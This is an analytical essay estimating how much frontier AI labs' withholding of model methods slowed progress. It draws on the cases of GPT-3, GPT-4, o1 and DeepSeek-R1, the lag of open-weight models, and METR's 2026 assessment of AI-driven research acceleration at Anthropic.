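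Other labs were slowest to match GPT-4 and quickest to match o1-preview. OpenAI withheld the methods behind both models, so something besides openness must explain much of the difference in speed.

### GPT-3 and a published method

Cottier compared nine models similar to GPT-3 and consulted about 30 experts. He found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but did not know how useful it would be or how predictably language models would improve with size. He doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to either lab. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another lab would have taken about six months to discover the scaling laws or build an equally capable model (90% interval 1 to 18 months).

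Smaller groups gained more from published details. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month on its own model by copying GPT-3's training settings. Because OpenAI hadn't released its training code, EleutherAI lost about two months and Meta only two weeks. Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings saves a follower 8% of the computing cost. Compute and expertise were much larger obstacles than missing details. OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments. Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B two years later, partly because chips had improved.

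On these estimates, the recipe saved other developers weeks, and the news that GPT-3 worked saved the top labs about half a year. A company reveals that its model works whenever it launches a product, even if it keeps the recipe secret. This supports the view that withholding details does little to slow progress at the frontier. However, GPT-3 was largely an enlarged GPT-2, so its paper contained few new techniques. Cottier also warns that his estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten.

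Labs didn't publish immediately even before they stopped publishing model details. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Any fair measure of the effect of secrecy has to compare today's delays with those earlier ones.

### The flat year after GPT-4

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by such a small margin that Anthropic had essentially only matched GPT-4.

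Some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker on ChinaTalk described the field as "closed-door research" and said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4. Secrecy could explain why other labs didn't advance the frontier, but not why OpenAI, which knew its own methods, didn't advance it that year either. GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, against 126.2 for the first GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that OpenAI built Turbo and the later GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. If so, the frontier stood still partly because OpenAI had other priorities.

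GPT-4's lead in compute explains some of that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 and about twenty times as much as Inflection-1, a rival model from June 2023, though the figures for GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1 are speculative. Claude 3 Opus, which finally matched GPT-4, used a similar amount of compute, and Anthropic wouldn't have had the chips for it any sooner if OpenAI had published its methods.

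Chips were also harder to get at the start of 2023, before that year's surge in sales, so a lab that needed a cluster of GPT-4's size had to wait for supply to grow or outbid other buyers. But scarcity doesn't explain well why Google's PaLM 2 scored only 114.7 in May 2023, because Google designs its own chips. Google announced a much larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, that December, but the index has no score for it. The flat year might look shorter if the index included that model.

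The time needed to train and test a model could account for most of the remaining delay. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and the training itself reportedly took 90 to 100 days. A rival that started training when GPT-4 was released and kept to OpenAI's timetable would have needed about 313 days, leaving less than six weeks of the 352 days unexplained. If the rival had spent only two months on testing, more than six months would be unexplained. Withheld methods could therefore have caused anything from almost none of the delay to more than half of it.

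The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't narrow this down, because the known dates for the two rival models mark different stages. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of GPT-3's release, but did not reveal it until December 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3 came out. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which matched GPT-4, almost twelve months after GPT-4's release. Measured by release dates, Anthropic was faster without a published recipe than DeepMind had been with one. Anthropic hasn't said when it finished training Claude 3 Opus, so outsiders can't compare the completion dates.

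### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1 on 12 September, contained some useful clues. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Charts showed scores rising with both more training and more thinking time. OpenAI also printed o1-preview's full reasoning on several sample problems.

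OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not give the model's size, training data, algorithm or rule for rewarding good answers. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the full text included user experience, competitive advantage and being able to monitor it for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

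*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek had released a smaller preview of its own reasoning model by November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The table shows the percentage scores the companies reported for single attempts, along with Epoch's ECI scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
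| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| ECI | 129 | 135.8 | 142.7 | 139.7 |

R1 beat o1 on mathematics but not on science. Its ECI score was about halfway between those of o1-preview and the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month before R1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from another lab to pass the full o1 on the ECI, just over three months after o1's release.

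DeepSeek still had to work out what to reward, which model to start from, and whether it needed people to write examples of good reasoning. It began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it gave its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems with answers that a computer could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the right format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that R1-Zero learned to reason without any human-written reasoning examples.

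The learning algorithm, GRPO, was DeepSeek's own. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and adjusts the model to make answers with a positive A more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Right answers then get an A of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Comparing answers with each other spares the developer from training a second large network to judge how promising each one is.

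R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this in four stages:

1. Train the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Have the resulting model write many answers, keep the best, and train on about 800,000 examples that also cover other kinds of writing.
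4. Apply reinforcement learning again, across all kinds of request, with added rewards from a network trained on human preferences.

Other labs could now follow a working sequence instead of searching for one. They could also download the weights, and the licence let them train new models on R1's answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). However, DeepSeek disclosed little about its data. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese labs had begun building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many had roughly caught up with the best open models within six months.

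DeepSeek may have had indirect help from OpenAI. According to Science News, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model could have included text from OpenAI's models. But in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the engineer Lewis Tunstall says that other labs' replications suggest the recipe works without such text. Labenz points out in *Emergency Pod* that the Chinese company Moonshot also released a reasoning model and a paper on the same day as R1. Two labs thus developed reasoning models at about the same time without OpenAI's recipe.

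By Buck and Anders's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before announcing it, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, making the total delay about fourteen months. Some of this delay would have happened anyway. If OpenAI had waited four to nine months to publish, as labs did with GPT-3 and Gopher, rivals would have learned of the method one to six months sooner. They might also have saved some of the four months DeepSeek took after the announcement, though they would still have needed time to train a model. Secrecy therefore probably added between one and ten months of delay, for what may be the most valuable method any lab withheld in these years.

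### How methods get out

A case from biology shows how far rivals can get once they know that something works. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first gave only an outline of its design. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team built a similar program within seven months. The team's program scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably used less compute. The ten-point gap may partly reflect details that DeepMind hadn't yet published.

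Evidence about staff moves is mostly anecdotal. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic had a working reasoning model of its own about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, Anthropic had probably already done related work or had some idea of what was coming. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but richer labs can also hire researchers away from smaller ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, so staff moves may help the leading labs at least as much as the labs behind them.

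Training on a rival's outputs is easier to document. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI converts to perhaps 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens from its own R1 model to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest, at 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. Epoch tentatively concludes that such copying can let a follower get several times more out of its compute, though it mainly helps a lab catch up.

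Methods spread fastest through papers from open labs, which closed labs can also read. GRPO is one method that spread this way. Big labs also still follow the academic literature.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a continuous measure of how far followers trail. From January to May 2026, they were an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the closed frontier, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch identified the most recent frontier model that the best open-weight model had matched, meaning the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of randomly resampled estimates. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

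Epoch earlier estimated the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 16 months it took an open-weight model to outscore GPT-4, unless Epoch counted models that nearly matched a score as having caught up. The small rise in the estimate since then is therefore weak evidence that withheld methods have become harder to learn.

Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags:

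| Measure | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General index from Artificial Analysis, one model | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, UK government institute | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The figures come, in order, from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and, for the last two rows, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Such lags probably understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't release all their best models.

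Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models have caught up twice as fast in each successive era. On their tests, an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they use to mark the start of the AI agent era. They base the trend on three eras and used different tests in each. Their early figure is especially doubtful. They found no open model that matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but Llama 2 was already level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI a year earlier.

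### Slower followers and a slower frontier

Secrecy slows the frontier only if DeepSeek or another rival would have used a withheld OpenAI method to build something better than OpenAI had, or if OpenAI lacks ideas that its rivals are hiding. A lag between open and closed models therefore doesn't show that the leader is progressing more slowly than it otherwise would.

In eight of the 17 changes of lead on the ECI up to June 2026, a company replaced its own model at the top. OpenAI led from September 2024 to early June 2026, except for 39 days when Google did. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led by mid-September, and Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

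The margins between labs were often small, and Google and Anthropic both took the lead at times, so they clearly had methods worth sharing. If OpenAI had needed little from its competitors, secrecy could have held them back for most of that period without slowing the frontier.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy might delay the frontier. Suppose a share s of the frontier's gains from new methods depends on ideas that other labs found first, and that secrecy makes each of those ideas arrive d months later. If ideas otherwise arrive at a steady rate, gains from methods run s × d months behind. With a share of one half, a five-month delay puts the frontier 2.5 months behind, and a ten-month delay puts it five months behind. In both cases the growth rate soon returns to normal, because each idea still arrives eventually.

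The calculation leaves out ideas that never reach other labs and combinations that nobody tries, both of which would make the loss keep growing. GPT-4 and o1 can't show how common those are, because in both cases rivals could test a product on the day it came out, so they knew there was something to look for.

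## How large a slowdown other causes could hide

Nobody can date an idea that never left a lab or a combination of ideas that no one tried, so these losses would appear only as slower progress at the frontier, and only if nothing else sped up progress in the same years. After the labs cut disclosure, two other developments probably sped it up. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, and by 2026 AI systems were doing a growing part of the labs' own research. Either could have hidden a slowdown caused by secrecy.

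### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training repeats a loop like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model writes out its working on problems that a program can mark, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters by

change in parameters ∝ average of A × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ log p is the adjustment that would raise that probability fastest. A is the attempt's reward compared with the average, as in GRPO. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

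Attempts in which the model checks a result or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so these habits become more common and the working gets longer, even though nothing in the formula favours a particular method.

The method can't improve a model on a problem the model never gets right. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. If it solves the problem on 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 6%. Labs therefore needed pre-trained models that could already solve hard problems occasionally. Producing those models took a lot of compute, and open publication could not have removed that requirement.

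Researchers had published most of the other ingredients before 2023. In 2017, OpenAI described PPO, the learning algorithm that DeepSeek later simplified into GRPO, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing itself. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of school math problems and a method for training one model to pick the best of another's solutions. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google found that showing the PaLM model a few worked examples raised its score on those problems from 18% to 57%.

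The closest precursor, a method called STaR, came two months later. Zelikman and colleagues had a small model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. Reasoning training uses much the same loop, but on harder problems and with far more compute.

Some relevant work came out after the GPT-4 report. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model trained to judge individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained to judge only final answers, and they released 800,000 human ratings of such steps. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. When DeepSeek built R1, it tried rewarding individual steps and found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation, so the public literature also contained false leads. OpenAI kept to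 itself how to make the training loop work at large scale and how far the gains would go.

### What the 2024 speedup can tell about secrecy

This history is consistent with both sides of the argument. Someone who thinks secrecy slows progress can argue that reasoning models used up ideas published between 2017 and 2022, and that the speedup shows how much those ideas had to offer. A skeptic can reply that OpenAI turned publicly available components into a major advance without its rivals' help, so secrecy does little harm. Neither argument establishes when reasoning models would have arrived if the labs had kept publishing.

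The date when the reasoning-model trend began matters more than its slope. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, reasoning models advanced the frontier by about 14 ECI points a year. If open publication had started the same trend five months earlier, the slope would be identical, but the frontier would be almost six points higher on every later date. An analyst who saw only the actual trend would find an acceleration and no sign of the five-month delay.

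Epoch AI also cautions that reasoning models can't be cleanly separated from other models. Within the same few months, labs made more use of reinforcement learning, let models write intermediate steps, and used more compute on each answer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as the example. If each unit of research effort produced more, total research output could rise even while secrecy wasted some of the effort.

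The boost may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in task length would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Any slowdown from secrecy that the boost is hiding might then become visible. None is visible yet, since METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in the essay.

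### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

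In METR's main public measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Drawing also on unpublished evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

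Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure is more relevant to the frontier as a whole. Both figures compare two periods after labs had stopped publishing model details, so neither measures what happened in 2023.

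EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but had no decisive evidence, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

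After the assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read the same scores differently, arguing in a new comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the ECI's 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, with no matching change at Anthropic. Anthropic's progress then sped up about twofold in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup may simply have been the result of large-scale reasoning training arriving there later.

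If so, the full benefit of reasoning training took about a year to spread from one leading lab to another. OpenAI's secrecy could explain only part of that year, because DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025 and Anthropic released its own reasoning model a month later. The rest of the delay would have to come from details that DeepSeek left out, or from Anthropic's resources and priorities.

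The scores might also reflect a single jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone are consistent with this, but notes that including the unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit well.

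The 80% guess is in dispute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of progress, and compute accounts for 45% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half. METR's confident finding doesn't contradict this, since it concerned compute for training models, not for experiments. Davidson instead assumes that only labour has grown faster.

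OpenAI's data give another reason to doubt a doubling from AI help at Anthropic, since a rival with models nearly as good should have seen some similar gain. Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens with coding tools in November as in July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. But experiments differ in value, so OpenAI could have had such a gain even with a nearly flat count.

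### What the redactions imply

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on similar grounds and added that the material had commercial value. A British parliamentary committee requested the full text and got the same explanation, its chair writes in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026).

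If Anthropic is right, its rivals are progressing more slowly than they would with the redacted material. The frontier is also advancing more slowly if one of them could have used that material to overtake Anthropic, and OpenAI was close enough in November to make that plausible. Anthropic's explanation is stronger evidence than a general claim of intellectual property because it gave a reason for cutting particular passages, which its own staff and METR had read.

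It is still a company's account of its own decision, with no estimate of how many months the material would save. Anthropic also had other motives for caution. It was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, and a company with this view could withhold anything that might help a rival even slightly.

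The redactions also removed the evidence most needed to test whether secrecy slowed progress. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders have only the ratio of two slopes, and cannot tell how much of it is due to methods, research compute or AI help. Even full publication might not settle the question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain after seeing it.

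### A bound on the hidden effect

Some arithmetic shows how large a loss could escape notice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Their yearly growth rates then add up on a logarithmic scale. Let compute grow 4.5-fold a year, as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and efficiency threefold:

ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.504 + 1.099 = 2.603

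Now suppose secrecy removes a quarter of efficiency growth, a loss similar in size to some that economists measured among outside researchers in genetics:

ln 4.5 + 0.75 × ln 3 = 1.504 + 0.824 = 2.328

Efficiency now grows about 2.3-fold a year, and total growth is about 11% lower. Compute growth of 5.9-fold a year would cancel the loss, since ln 5.9 is about 1.78. Epoch estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows between four- and sixfold a year, so outsiders could easily miss a rise to 5.9-fold.

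An 11% loss would be hard to detect even without the extra compute. Epoch estimated that the ECI grew 15.5 points a year after April 2024, with an interval of 13 to 18. If ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithms above, and open publication would have produced 15.5 points a year, an 11% loss would leave 13.9, well inside the interval. Halving efficiency growth would leave 12.2, just outside it, and ending efficiency growth would leave 9. The lower end of the interval is 16% below the central estimate, so on these assumptions efficiency growth would have to fall by more than about 38% to push the ECI's growth below the interval.

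The threshold depends on how much of total progress comes from efficiency:

| Yearly compute growth | Yearly efficiency growth | Fall in total if a quarter of efficiency growth is lost | Compute growth that cancels it | Loss of efficiency growth that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 2-fold | 8% | 5.4-fold | 51% |
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 11% | 5.9-fold | 38% |
| 4.5-fold | 6-fold | 14% | 7.0-fold | 30% |
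| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 18% | 2.1-fold | 23% |

The last row uses OpenAI's slower compute growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Methods mattered more in that period, so losing a quarter of the progress from methods would have been just large enough to detect, which isn't true in the other rows.

These thresholds depend on an assumed pace under open publication, and nobody knows what that pace would have been. The interval of 13 to 18 points a year describes only how precisely Epoch measured the actual pace. The trend can rule out a large fall from an assumed rate, but it can't rule out that labs would have reached 20 points a year if they had kept publishing model details.

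Other causes of progress widen the range further. The next table converts the effect of each into the same units. It treats the example's threefold efficiency growth as the amount that secrecy could reduce. For reasoning, it spreads Epoch's rough tenfold gain over the 2.4 years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and for AI help, it applies METR's 1.4-fold acceleration to the example's total.

| What could offset a loss | Addition to yearly logarithmic growth | Share of efficiency growth it could replace |
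|---|---|---|
| Compute growing 6-fold instead of 4.5-fold | 0.29 | 26% |
| Reasoning models: better training only | 0.48 | 44% |
| Reasoning models: better training and longer thinking | 0.96 | 87% |
| AI help with research, if it caused half the acceleration | 0.52 | 47% |
| AI help with research, if it caused 80% | 0.83 | 76% |

Reasoning training could therefore have hidden a severe loss of other new methods. The efficiency estimates for GPT-5 make a loss that severe unlikely at OpenAI, because other gains appeared to continue at about their old rate. But that result depends on the same rough tenfold figure. AI help could have hidden a large loss only after about October 2025, so it can't explain why earlier trends held up.

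Cotra estimates that efficiency would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, on a logarithmic scale, for AI to double overall progress through better methods alone. In the example above, where methods contribute 42% of the total, efficiency would have to grow 3.4 times as fast. An acceleration that large would also hide any plausible slowdown from secrecy.

Only the eighteen months between GPT-4 and o1-preview were free of both reasoning models and substantial AI help, so a loss from secrecy would have been easiest to see then. The frontier did slow, but only part of the loss from missing papers should have arrived by the end of that period. If papers take four years on average to affect frontier models, 31% of the eventual loss would have arrived by September 2024, or 53% if they take two years. An eventual loss of a quarter of efficiency growth would therefore have lowered total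 growth by only 3% to 6% by then. Growth fell far more than that in the standstill after GPT-4, so a moderate loss of this kind can't be the main cause.

A hidden 11% reduction in the growth rate from March 2023 to December 2026 would put the frontier nearly five months behind where it would have been with open publication. If the loss built up gradually, the delay would be about two and a half months with an average lag of two years, and under two months with an average lag of four years.

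### Better tests and what spoils them

Comparing labs by the date they closed would reveal little, since each lab's secrecy mainly harms its rivals, and OpenAI and Google closed only two months apart. A researcher could instead compare labs by how much they had relied on others, and estimate

Δgᵢ = a + b × Eᵢ + error

where Δgᵢ is the change in lab i's efficiency growth after 2023 and Eᵢ is the share of its earlier methods that came from labs which later closed. A negative b would mean that the labs most dependent on others slowed the most. But there are only about ten labs to compare. The most dependent ones also tend to be small, and could have fallen behind for lack of chips or staff. Measuring Δgᵢ requires training compute figures that most of them keep private.

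Another approach is to compare closed research areas with those that stayed open. Closed labs kept publishing on safety, and Chinese labs kept publishing on model design and reinforcement learning. If yearly gains in a closed area fell by 10% while those in a similar open area rose by 5%, the estimated effect of closure would be a fall of 15 percentage points. Murray and colleagues used this method for mice, and it works only if gains in both areas would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. Labs hide the areas they expect to be most profitable and move researchers and chips into them, which would make closed areas look productive even if secrecy harmed them. Researchers in open areas also lose whatever they would have borrowed from the closed ones.

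Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers could serve as a small experiment. A researcher could do what Gross did with wartime patents and check whether the embargoed papers led to less later work than similar papers published without delay. DeepMind would have to reveal which papers it delayed. It also reportedly chose them for their strategic value, so they may have attracted more follow-up work than the others regardless of the delay. The comparison would also leave out papers that were never published.

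Recent disclosures by the labs may be more useful. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training loss, or error in predicting text, for models going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want measures that could help labs agree on limits to the pace of development, but the data are also suited to testing whether progress slowed after labs stopped publishing model details, because pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the largest confounder in 2024.

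With training compute for each model, loss would give a direct estimate of efficiency. OpenAI's formula in the GPT-4 report, L = aC^b + c, can be turned round to give the compute that the old method would need to reach a new model's loss:

efficiency gain = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b) / C_new

The labs would have to release the constants and each model's compute, and measure loss on the same text, none of which could have appeared in the training data. Even then, OpenAI's series begins only a year before GPT-4, too late to estimate the earlier pace well. AI help with research would still affect the newest models.

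Anthropic has proposed regular publication of some figures that could correct for this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute. These figures would help separate the effect of AI help from that of new ideas in future years, but they can't be used to reconstruct what happened in 2022.

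An outside auditor with access to several labs could measure the delays between labs directly. For each important method, the auditor would record when each lab first got it working and whether the others lacked it, then publish only the distribution of the gaps, so that rivals would learn how long methods stay secret but not what they are. METR has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. A lab with redaction rights could still withhold the result, and staff may not remember when they first heard an idea through gossip. The auditor would also need to estimate how much each method improved the models.
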